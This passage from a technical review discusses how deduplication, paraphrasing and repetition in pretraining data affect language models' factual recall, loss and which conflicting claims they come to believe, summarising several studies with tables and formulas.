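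The researchers then tested whether the models could supply a missing detail, such as a person's university. When the prompt included the rest of the original biography and a list of possible answers, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose correctly 100% of the time, compared with 89% for the model trained on paraphrases. But when the prompt gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recalled details more accurately than the one trained on exact copies at high numbers of repetitions.

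This advantage depended on the model's size and the form of the test. The smaller model trained on paraphrases could not produce the details when it had to write the answer itself.

Another result from the main experiment fits Allen-Zhu and Li's proposed explanation. The exact-copy models, which saw each biography's details in a fixed order, recalled later details less well when the prompt contained only the person's name and nationality. Email addresses and identification numbers were exceptions.

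Both models trained on paraphrased test questions did no better than guessing on the originals, which came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four answer choices per question. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a handful of leaked questions may memorize them without getting better at the task.

The models trained on paraphrases may also have lacked the skill to answer multiple-choice questions. They were trained on only 100 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model trained on that many tokens without any inserted text scored 28% on MMLU, while the same model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 54%. The models trained on paraphrases might therefore have learned some of the answers without being able to choose the right option, so their scores are weak evidence that paraphrases fail to teach facts.

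### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the tests include different amounts of the training text in their prompts. Chang and colleagues gave the model almost a whole sentence and asked for its ending. Exact copies worked at least as well as paraphrases in that test, and also when *Hubble*'s prompts included the rest of a biography. Paraphrases worked better when the prompt contained only a name. People rarely quote the original text when they ask a chatbot about something, so the name-only tests are probably closer to normal use.

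Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, offer another possible explanation for why Allen-Zhu and Li found a large benefit from paraphrasing and Chang and colleagues did not. They found that paraphrasing helped at smaller batch sizes and that the benefit shrank as the batch size grew. But Chang and colleagues saw no clear advantage in retention for paraphrased facts even with the smaller batch size, so batch size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

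Lee, Huang and colleagues also tested text that explains the same material in a new way. They chose 36 recent documents absent from OLMo-2's training data: computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. Language models wrote paraphrases of each document, and also blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about it. The researchers then continued training OLMo-2 on different mixtures, keeping the total number of tokens about these subjects the same. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained under conditions close to its original training.

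| Training text | Multiple-choice questions on stated facts | Log-probability of the original phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | −16.3 |
| Repeated originals | 37.2% | −10.0 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | −10.3 |
| Originals, paraphrases and new explanations | 40.3% | −9.6 |
| New explanations only | 42.3% | −12.0 |

Paraphrases made almost no difference to the multiple-choice score. The new explanations raised it by several points, even though they contained the tested phrases less often than the originals or paraphrases. However, training only on the new explanations made the model worse at completing sentences close to the originals. As in *Hubble*, which training text worked best depended on how closely the test followed the original wording.

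Larger models benefited more from new explanations, and the 1-billion-parameter model gained little from them. The explanations could also contain context that the original documents lacked. This suggests that removing close paraphrases may do less harm than removing articles that explain the same facts differently, but a loose semantic deduplication threshold could remove both.

### Rare facts have fewer restatements to lose

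The number of documents that mention a fact strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this for trivia questions. They estimated the number of relevant training documents by counting those that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as "Dante" and "Florence" for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

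The counts are rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% were partly relevant. The method also doesn't distinguish between reprints, rewordings and independent reports, so we can't tell which of them helped the model.

People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models. This suggests that models don't do worse on rare facts simply because those facts are harder to learn. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues also tested the effect of the documents directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then training it again without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, because the original model had rarely answered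 them correctly anyway.

They estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is a very long extrapolation from models that are now old, and training methods have since improved. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that models still fail on rare and specialized knowledge, even though larger models do better on average.

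Forgetting may explain the pattern. Chang and colleagues propose a *learnability threshold*, which is the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. With a longer gap, the model loses what it gained from one exposure before the next. They estimated that their 7-billion-parameter models would lose everything they had gained on reworded sentences after about 70 billion to 300 billion tokens of further training. But training continued for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so these estimates are extrapolated to more than ten times the measured range. Chang and colleagues also caution that the true threshold probably differs between facts.

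Suppose the threshold is 100 billion tokens and a model trains on 10 trillion. A fact with 150 evenly spaced mentions appears every 67 billion tokens, often enough for the model to learn it. If a filter deletes half the mentions, the gap grows to 133 billion tokens and the model no longer learns the fact. For a fact with 15,000 mentions, the same filter widens the gap from 0.7 billion to 1.3 billion tokens, still far below the threshold.

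On this account, the facts most at risk from deduplication are uncommon ones restated just often enough for a model to learn. A fact mentioned once has no restatements to remove, and the model would probably fail to recall it with or without deduplication.

The details of the filter also matter. SemDeDup can delete a document because of one close match, so it could halve the mentions of a fact that appears only twice. CuraWeb's voting rule requires several matches, so it gives the rarest facts some protection. Varying only the sentence order helped a lot in the biography experiment, but filters that compare meaning could remove the reordered copies. Two orderings of a typical biography from that experiment have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.35, so MinHash would usually keep both, but their embeddings would probably be very close.

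None of the studies discussed so far has directly measured how well a model recalls particular facts before and after semantic deduplication. The tests of SemDeDup on text measured perplexity, and those of D4 and CuraWeb also used benchmark averages. These averages could stay the same or rise while the model lost many uncommon facts. The conclusion that paraphrase-level deduplication would make such facts harder to recall is therefore an inference from experiments that added paraphrases and from one in which researchers deleted every relevant document they could find.

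### Adding paraphrases on purpose

Some developers remove copies from their corpora but also add paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li recommended adding paraphrases of rare but important information, and noted that a small model can do the rewriting because it doesn't need to know the facts. In WRAP, a widely used method that Maini and colleagues introduced in *Rephrasing the Web* in 2024, a language model rewrites web passages in several styles, including questions and answers. Another method, Nemotron-CC, uses five kinds of prompt to produce summaries, lists of facts, question-and-answer pairs and encyclopedia-style text.

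*AFCS* compares both with its own method, which extracts individual facts and then generates text about each one. All three methods started from the same encyclopedia articles. The researchers further trained a partly trained Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of the rewritten text from each method. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of factual questions.

| Rewriting method | SimpleQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
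|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 3.6% | 23.1% | 27.8% |
| WRAP | 4.0% | 25.7% | 27.1% |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.0% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| AFCS | 5.6% | 29.8% | 29.8% |

These gains are hard to interpret because the main comparison didn't include a model trained for 20 billion tokens on the original articles. Some of the improvement may come from training on more encyclopedia content in any form.

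Comparing the methods is more informative because they used the same source articles and amount of training. Rewriting a whole passage tends to leave out secondary people, table entries and exact dates. For articles with at least 100 facts, WRAP's output covered 61% of the facts and AFCS's covered 83%. A developer who keeps only the rewritten version would therefore lose some facts.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a Russian language model, includes the missing comparison. The model's developers selected encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to an internal test and continued training the model on different versions of those pages.

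| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Repeated originals | 59.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 59.6% |
| Rewrites only | 61.8% |
| Repeated originals and questions | 62.7% |
| Repeated originals and rewrites | 64.1% |
| Repeated originals, questions and rewrites | 66.4% |

Rewrites did somewhat better than repeated originals, and combining the two did better than either alone. This is good evidence that exact copies and paraphrases complement each other, at least in short training runs on pages chosen because they contain the answers.

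The benefits were smaller at full scale, where several rewriting methods that had worked in small experiments no longer gave statistically significant gains. Longer training runs on a much larger corpus also fell short of expectations, and sometimes did worse than short runs. The developers think this happened because each useful fact made up a smaller share of the larger corpus. Going through the data more times did not solve the problem. They then generated rewrites for about 30% of their factual web documents, which raised the score on another test by about 3 percentage points in a short run.

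Repeated wording also influenced how the model answered. The developers had added synthetic answers about people's ages that always included a birth date. The trained model then gave birth dates nobody asked for, and when a prompt included an example with a birth year, it sometimes gave a year instead of an age. After the developers rewrote the synthetic answers in different styles and contexts, these errors disappeared from the examples they tested.

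Other results suggest that rewriting helps most when good data is scarce. *Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025) trained models on a limited amount of text and found that adding simplified versions worked better than repeating the originals. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite web pages faithfully, reports that prompting a model to rephrase them gave little overall improvement over the original text. This measured general performance, so gains in factual recall could have gone undetected.

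Developers who use both rewriting and semantic deduplication need to consider which to run first. Deduplicating last could delete many of the paraphrases they just generated. The AFCS pipeline avoids this by applying narrower rules to its own output, such as removing identical questions and keeping at most two questions per fact. Deduplicating first protects the new paraphrases, but the developers' choice of documents to rewrite then affects how often each claim appears in training, including any false claims in those documents.

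## When does a paraphrase add as little to training as an exact copy?

Developers usually judge a corpus by the trained model's average loss on all kinds of text it hasn't seen, rather than by how well the model recalls particular facts. By that measure, a repeated document uses up training that could have gone to a new one. A reworded copy would be just as wasteful if it changed the model's parameters in the same way as an exact copy.

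### What exact repetition costs

Exact copies can harm a model as well as take up space in its training data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10% from a small set of documents repeated many times. When that set was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size trained without the repetition.

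The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a model can't memorize a large set it sees only a few times, and can memorize a tiny set with little of its capacity. In between, they think, the model can memorize the set, but doing so takes up much of its capacity.

"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" uses rough numbers to explain why training would favour memorizing repeated text even when this makes the model worse at predicting new text. The 800-million-parameter model normally has a loss of about 2.0 per token and a model half its size about 2.2, while fully memorized text has a loss of 0. If the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% of its training data and does only as well as the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, which is below its normal 2.0.

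Repetition also damaged a more general skill, copying text from earlier in the context. The researchers pasted the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row and measured how well each model predicted it. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most damaging number of repeats, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. Their loss on ordinary text rose much less.

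All these models trained on the same amount of text, so the small ones had far more tokens per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead scaled the amount of text with model size, using 20 tokens per parameter in their main comparison. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages. They again made repeats 10% of the tokens, and varied how many times each repeated document appeared.

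At the worst number of repeats, loss was 1.0 to 4.2% higher than without repetition. These small increases matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. The 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a model trained without repetition on 67% of the compute, so repetition effectively wasted a third of its compute. If the repeats had simply been useless, they would have wasted only about a tenth. For the smallest model, repetition wasted 19% of the compute.

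The worst number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. For a model with *N* parameters, the fitted trend is

$$R_{\text{peak}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10} \, N^{-0.96}$$

This trend gives about 8 repeats at 7 billion parameters and 1 at 62 billion. A value of 1 means no repetition, so the trend can't continue that far. Chudnovsky and colleagues also caution against using it for exact predictions about very large models. They ran each setting only once, and their conversion from loss to compute is based on six training runs.

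Repeating a whole corpus a few times does much less harm than repeating a small part of it many times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset can work better than one pass over a dataset ten times larger, if developers adjust the training settings. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* analyzes a much simpler kind of model mathematically and finds that the first few passes help nearly as much as new data, and that the benefit levels off later for larger datasets. A news story that hundreds of sites have reworded is closer to a small part repeated many times, if the model treats the rewordings as repeats.

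### Do different wordings change a model in the same way?

Kazdan and colleagues tested this by comparing gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how to adjust the parameters to make the text more probable. If two texts have gradients that point in the same direction, training on either one changes the model in much the same way. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, as it does for embeddings.

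The researchers took 1,000 educational web pages and made several altered versions of each. For each version, they either replaced about 5% of the characters at random, deleted about 5% of the words, capitalized every other letter, or translated the page into Chinese, French or German. They then computed the gradient of every version in models of different sizes and compared it with the gradient of the original. They used pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

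In weak models, the gradients depended mostly on language and letter case. Several kinds of altered page were no more similar to their originals than unrelated English pages were to each other, and some were less similar. In stronger models, altered pages were consistently more similar to their originals than unrelated pages were to each other. The same change occurred during training, and larger models reached a given separation in fewer steps.

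Two earlier studies suggest that alignment across languages can start from a very low level. An influence function estimates how much a training text affects a model's output. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), English training texts had almost no influence on two test passages translated into Korean and Turkish when the model had 810 million parameters. Their influence grew steadily with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) reports average gradient similarities between 0.04 and 0.17 for matching English and French text in small models.

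The alterations Kazdan and colleagues made did not include free paraphrase. A translation usually follows its source sentence by sentence, while someone who rewords a news story may reorder it, drop details and change the emphasis. Those changes could make a paraphrase's gradient less similar to the original's than a translation's would be. But a paraphrase stays in the same language as the original, which could make its gradient more similar, especially in a weak model.

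Some evidence suggests that models don't simply treat paraphrases as more alike as they get larger. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compares models' internal representations of Serbian text in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and of paraphrases. In larger models, paraphrases were slightly less similar to each other, but similarity fell more for unrelated sentences, so paraphrases stood out more from unrelated text. Larger models may be picking up finer differences between wordings. The paper measures representations rather than gradients, so its findings don't contradict the results of Kazdan and colleagues, but they make it risky to extend those results to paraphrases.

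### Close neighbours in a growing corpus

The number of texts in a corpus that share a meaning matters more if strong models treat them as repeats. The nearest-neighbour comparison by Kazdan and colleagues covered about 190 million educational web pages that had already been deduplicated.

If *N* documents were spread evenly in *d* dimensions, the gap between 1 and the cosine similarity of nearest neighbours would shrink as the collection grew, in proportion to

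$$N^{-2/d}$$

With 20 dimensions, for example, a collection ten times larger would have gaps about 21% smaller. The real pages followed this kind of law in samples of up to about a million. Above 10 million, the gaps shrank much faster and the share of pages with a very close neighbour rose faster. A developer who estimated redundancy from a small sample would therefore underestimate it in the full corpus.

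The researchers repeated the test on Recycling the Web, a corpus of 44 million documents written by a language model. The results departed from the law at about a tenth of the size. Developers who use synthetic text to extend a corpus may run into redundancy sooner than they would expect from the number of tokens.

However, these results are counts of close embeddings, and the CuraWeb checks showed that even texts with very close embeddings, such as templated pages, often differ in meaning.

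### The effective number of documents

Kazdan and colleagues also derived a formula for how much redundancy reduces the value of a corpus. Suppose a model trains on *n* documents drawn at random from *K* equally common meanings. Each document's gradient has a part shared by all documents, a part shared by every text with the same meaning, and a part that depends on the wording. *ρ* is the fraction of the variation between documents' gradients that comes from meaning. It is 0 if the gradients of paraphrases share only what all documents share, and 1 if wording makes no difference to the gradient.

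Let *σ*² be the variance of a single gradient. The variance of the average of *n* gradients follows in three steps:

- Each of the *n* gradients contributes *σ*² to the variance of their sum.
- There are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Each pair has the same meaning with probability 1/*K*, and contributes *ρσ*² if it does and nothing if it doesn't.
- Averaging divides the total by *n*².

The result is

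$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left(n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{K}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\rho(n-1)}{K}\right)$$

If all the documents had different meanings, the variance would be *σ*² divided by the number of documents. The effective number of documents is the number that would give the same variance in that case:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(n-1)/K}$$

The table applies this to a corpus with 1 million distinct meanings.

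| *ρ* | Effective documents out of 10 million | Effective documents out of 100 million | Upper limit (*K*/*ρ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 million | 16.7 million | 20 million |
| 0.2 | 3.3 million | 4.8 million | 5 million |
| 0.8 | 1.1 million | 1.2 million | 1.25 million |
| 1 | 0.9 million | 1.0 million | 1 million |

At *ρ* = 0.8, rewordings add almost as little as exact copies (the last row). Expanding the corpus from 10 million to 100 million documents without adding new meanings would then have almost no benefit, whereas at *ρ* = 0.05 it would more than double the effective number. If *ρ* rises with model capability, the same corpus can be effectively smaller for a stronger model.

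The gradient test doesn't give a value of *ρ* for the formula, because it compared whole gradients, including the part shared by all documents, which *ρ* leaves out. A value for translations also might not apply to paraphrases.

The formula can also give strange results when some meanings are much more common than others. In that case, Kazdan and colleagues replace *K* with 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of all the meanings. Suppose one template makes up 1% of the 10 million documents and the other 99% are spread evenly over 990,000 meanings. *K* falls from 1 million to about 9,900, and at *ρ* = 0.2 the effective number falls from 3.3 million to about 49,000, even though the other 9.9 million documents still contain everything they did before.

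The formula is therefore a better guide to how strongly repeated content dominates the average gradient than to how much a model can learn from the corpus. It does suggest that a few huge groups matter more than many small ones, as Penedo and colleagues concluded from FineWeb.

### Training runs with exact copies as a stand-in

Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize texts with the same meaning, so they used exact repeats in place of paraphrases, which they describe as a worst case. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million different documents. The small pools produced many repeats.

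The smallest models did almost as well with a small pool of text as with practically unlimited text, but the gap grew with model size. A developer who tested a corpus on small models would therefore overestimate how well the full-sized model would do.

The researchers then fitted a correction that predicts the increase in loss from the amount of compute and the pool size. Its predictions of the final loss were off by 0.77% on average, or 0.90% when they estimated the pool size from nearest-neighbour similarities. Estimating the pool size this way could be useful because nobody knows how many distinct meanings a real corpus contains. But the estimate is easier with exact repeats, whose embeddings have a similarity of 1. To use it on paraphrases, a developer would first need to measure how similar known paraphrases are.

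The damage grew partly because larger models trained on more text, so they repeated each document in a small pool more often. At 20 tokens per parameter and roughly 1,000 tokens per document, the smallest model would train on each document in the 100,000-document pool about 7 times, and the largest about 69 times.

Kazdan and colleagues allow for this in their correction. A simpler version, in which sensitivity to meaning stays constant as models grow, fitted less well, which they take as support for the idea that sensitivity increases. The experiment can't really show that, because two identical documents have identical gradients in any model, however weak, so the runs contain no information about how a model's treatment of different wordings changes with size. The extra damage could instead come from larger models' greater capacity to memorize, as in the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues,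 whose team shares members with Kazdan's.

These runs are good evidence that, when the repeats are exact, limited variety hurts larger models more than smaller ones. They don't prove that paraphrases hurt a model with many billions of parameters in the same way, or that removing the paraphrases would help it.

### Training on real paraphrases

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compares training on paraphrases with training on exact repeats. The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters, and the text came from Dolma 3. A small language model rewrote each document up to 16 times as questions, tables and other formats.

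They measured the value of the extra text with a number *η*, which is 1 if a repeated or paraphrased token lowers the loss as much as a new one and 0 if it doesn't help. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* new tokens and *D′* extra ones, the predicted loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

where the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. As *D′* grew, *η* fell, so the total benefit levelled off for both repeats and paraphrases. It levelled off at a lower value in larger models, and the decline was much steeper for paraphrases.

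The fitted formula implies that, at 20 new tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrases can help a 50-million-parameter model as much as new text about 18 times the size of the original corpus. The limit for exact repeats is about 11 times. For a 600-million-parameter model, the limits are about 0.7 times for paraphrases and 4 times for repeats. When the extra text is the same size as the original corpus, a paraphrased token helps this larger model about half as much as a new one, and a repeated token helps about 90% as much.

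In the larger models, a paraphrase could add even less than an exact copy. This fits the idea that rewordings become redundant as models improve, but the paraphrases may also have been poor training text for this test. They came from a weak model and looked like question lists and tables, while the test measured loss on ordinary documents. Qin and colleagues predict that paraphrasing will be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, over ten times the size of any model they trained.

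Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, and its loss was 3.55 with the best number of passes they found. They then added versions of each document that Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, had rewritten in the style of an encyclopedia. With 32 rewrites per document, the loss fell to 3.41 and seemed unlikely to fall much further with more. They estimated that reaching that loss without rewrites would have taken 1.48 times as much web text.

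These paraphrases clearly added something that exact repeats could not, but their roughly 3.7 billion tokens were worth only about as much as 96 million tokens of new web text. Some of that value may have come from Llama's own knowledge, though Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain all of it. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64.

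The two studies are compatible because Kim and colleagues had less than one token of web text per parameter, and Qin and colleagues also found paraphrases most useful for small models with little data. Developers with plenty of unused text of similar quality would usually do better to train on that than on copies or paraphrases.

### Redundant on average but useful for one fact

Paraphrases greatly improved factual recall in the biography experiments, but they can add almost nothing by these measures, because average loss barely reflects recall of any one fact. Nine rewordings of the Velm Bridge story among 10 million documents would have almost no effect on average loss, even if they determined whether the model could recall which bridge had cracks.

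Similar gradients make paraphrases redundant on average, but the similarity can also help a model learn a fact. If two wordings change the parameters in similar ways, the second strengthens what the model learned from the first.

The three-part gradient used by Kazdan and colleagues also suggests why paraphrases might do this better than copies. If *ρ* is 0.2, wording accounts for four times as much of the variation as meaning. Ten exact copies increase both parts equally, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1 in favour of wording. With ten independent rewordings, the meaning parts still add up, but the wording parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so the ratio becomes 2.5 to 1 in favour of meaning. This is only an inference from a simplified formula, and the advantage would be smaller for light rewordings that share most of their words.

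A paraphrase that only changes the wording may also add no more than an exact copy. In the experiment with recent papers, court opinions and medical cases, Lee, Huang and colleagues included multiple-choice questions that required the model to combine facts from the text or draw conclusions from them. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% before training on any of the documents, 42.1% after training on repeated originals, and 41.7% after training on the originals plus nine paraphrases of each. Adding new explanations of the same material, such as blog posts, raised the score to 49.2%.

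## Does the number of copies change what a model takes to be true?

In the experiments on recall, all the texts about a given fact agreed. Real corpora also contain texts that contradict each other, and the number on each side could affect which claim a model prefers.

Someone weighing the evidence should count independent reports instead of texts. A second inspector who examines a bridge could find that the first was wrong, so their agreement is evidence. A reprint would repeat the first inspector's report whether it was right or wrong, so it adds nothing. Many reports fall in between, such as two articles by reporters who interviewed the same engineer. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for such cases. If *k* sources make normally distributed errors of equal variance, and any two of them have errors with correlation *c*,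 the sources together are worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}$$

independent ones. Ten independent sources (*c* = 0) count as ten, and ten copies (*c* = 1) count as one. At *c* = 0.5, ten sources are worth only about 1.8.

Next-token training makes no such distinction. Suppose a fraction *f* of the texts on a question support claim Y and the rest support a rival, and the model gives Y a probability of *q*. Its average loss on the word that decides between the claims is

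$$L(q) = -f \log q - (1-f)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *q* = *f*. If nothing else in the text helps to predict which claim comes next, the model does best by matching how often each one occurs, copies included.

### One source with 100 texts against ten independent reports

Suppose claim Y comes from a single source and appears in 100 texts, of which 50 are identical, 20 are lightly edited and 30 are reworded. A rival claim, X, appears in ten independent reports. The table shows how different kinds of deduplication would change Y's apparent prevalence. The last column is the log-odds of Y against X for a model that exactly matched the frequencies.

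| Treatment of the corpus | Texts for Y | Texts for X | Y's share | Log-odds of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 100 | 10 | 91% | 2.3 |
| Exact deduplication | 51 | 10 | 84% | 1.6 |
| Exact and near-duplicate deduplication | 31 | 10 | 76% | 1.1 |
| Copies merged by source | 1 | 10 | 9% | −2.3 |
| Each claim merged into one text | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

The usual methods delete 69 of Y's 100 texts, but Y still outnumbers X three to one because the 30 rewordings remain. Only merging by source puts X ahead. Semantic deduplication can't do this reliably, because rewordings and independent reports often have similar embeddings. If a filter merged X's ten reports into one and missed all of Y's rewordings, Y's share would rise to 97%.

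A reader who knew the sources would favour X even more strongly than the counts in the merged corpus suggest. Suppose exactly one of the claims is true, both seem equally likely at first, and a single report is right 65% of the time, the figure Shao and colleagues use in their experiments. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. X has nine more sources than Y, so the odds in its favour are 1.86<sup>9</sup>, or about 260 to 1. Someone who mistook all 110 texts for independent reports would be practically certain of Y.

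Without deduplication, training would penalize a model for counting sources instead of copies. A model that gave Y a probability of 91% would have an average loss of 0.30 on the deciding word, compared with 2.19 for a model that gave it 9%.

The table assumes that every text counts equally, which may be wrong. In the biography experiments, models often answered questions in new wording better after training on varied texts than after training on identical ones. If beliefs work the same way, Y's 30 rewordings could matter more than its 50 identical copies, and exact deduplication would change the model's answers less than the table suggests.

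Models can also use the context to predict which claim comes next. If all of Y's texts carried the same agency credit, a model could learn to predict Y after that credit and X elsewhere. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models trained on conflicting information preferred some kinds of source, such as newspapers and scientific reports, over others. Its hypothesis is that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of their data. If so, copying a source's texts could strengthen the preference for its claims both by repeating them and by making its style seem to agree with more of the corpus. The second effect is only an inference from the paper's hypothesis.

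### Training on a rising share of false text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false text directly. They trained finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters further on new text, a method called continued pretraining. They chose 52 questions with well-established answers, such as what the capital of France is, and paired each with a plausible wrong answer, in this case Marseille. The training text presented the right and wrong answers in many styles, including news stories, encyclopedia entries and forum posts.

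| Share of training text with the wrong answer | Responses that gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

(The paper's abstract gives a rate above 55% for shares from 50% upward, but its detailed results show 27–33% at 50%.)

Typically 25 to 35% of responses at each level matched neither answer or showed no clear preference. If we leave these out and take midpoints, the wrong answer makes up about 10% of the clear responses in the first row, 43% in the second and 86% in the third. These percentages are close to the share of false text, but they aren't good evidence that the models matched frequencies, because they pool many questions and the models had already learned most of the right answers in their original training.

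Models also changed their beliefs abruptly, keeping a preference through a long stretch of training and then switching within a short one. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly a million tokens at the batch size used. If large corpora behave similarly, deleting some copies of a claim could prevent a switch in one case and make no difference in another.

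In Churina and colleagues' experiment, every claim appeared in many wordings and none of the texts had a real source, so they did not compare identical copies with rewordings, or one source with several. Training length was fixed, so raising the share of false text also raised the number of false texts, and the experiment can't separate the two. The false text severely damaged the models' commonsense reasoning, whereas continued pretraining without it did only modest harm. The training text contained only these questions and answers, while any one claim would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

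Most evidence from ordinary pretraining is correlational. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicted whether a model could recall it, in every language tested. The study measured recall of true facts, so it doesn't show what happens when two claims conflict.

### When the truth and an error are equally common

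If models only matched frequencies, they would have no preference between a true claim and a false one that appeared equally often. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

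Measuring the preference is harder than it looks. Suppose the errors on a problem can take five forms. A model that matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. In any comparison with a single wrong answer, the correct one wins easily, even though the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore counted every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could produce. If the correct answer has probability *p* and the *n* possible wrong answers have probabilities *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>*n*</sub>, the correct answer's share is

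$$\frac{p}{p + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}$$

A model that matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Correct answer's share, random errors | Correct answer's share, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model only modestly preferred the correct answer to random errors. The smaller models gave a lot of probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training, so their low scores don't mean they preferred errors. A similar model did the same even after training on correct solutions alone.

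None of the models preferred the truth to the consistent false rule. The scores in the last column are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts get higher probabilities. Results were similar for larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct answer's share was about 55 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a consistent rule.

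Once the false rule became more common than the truth, the models favoured it. When it supplied 60% of the solutions, they preferred its answer in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90% of pairs. The bias in pairwise comparisons doesn't affect these figures, because a consistent rule gives only one wrong answer to each problem.

In this respect, a widely copied falsehood resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors. If many people misremember a date independently, their errors may be spread over several years, while the accurate reports all give the same date. Copies of one mistaken report all give the same wrong date, even when reworded. Deduplication would matter most for this kind of error, but these experiments used mathematics, where a model can sometimes work out the answer, as it can't for a fact such as whether a particular bridge has cracks.

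Krestnikov has withdrawn several conclusions from the first version of the paper, which argued that models prefer whichever set of answers they can compress more easily. The main evidence was an experiment that increased the number of false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the correct answer's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share against all the possible errors barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The pairwise rate rose only because the second rule split the false answers' probability between two forms.

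Another experiment made a single false rule harder to store by increasing its constants from 1 to 64. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible wrong answers. Krestnikov now presents both experiments as examples of how the narrower measures mislead. The revised paper also drops the claims that consistent errors do better than the truth and that a preference for truth appears at every model size. The simplest version of the second experiment used a single consistent rule, yet the correct answer still got 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

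### Texts that repeat a claim in order to deny it

Apparent prevalence depends on what each text asserts, so a text that debunks a claim should count against it, but training may not work that way. Slocum and colleagues found that putting a disclaimer before false documents didn't stop a model from believing them. Researchers have since tested much stronger warnings and named the effect negation neglect.

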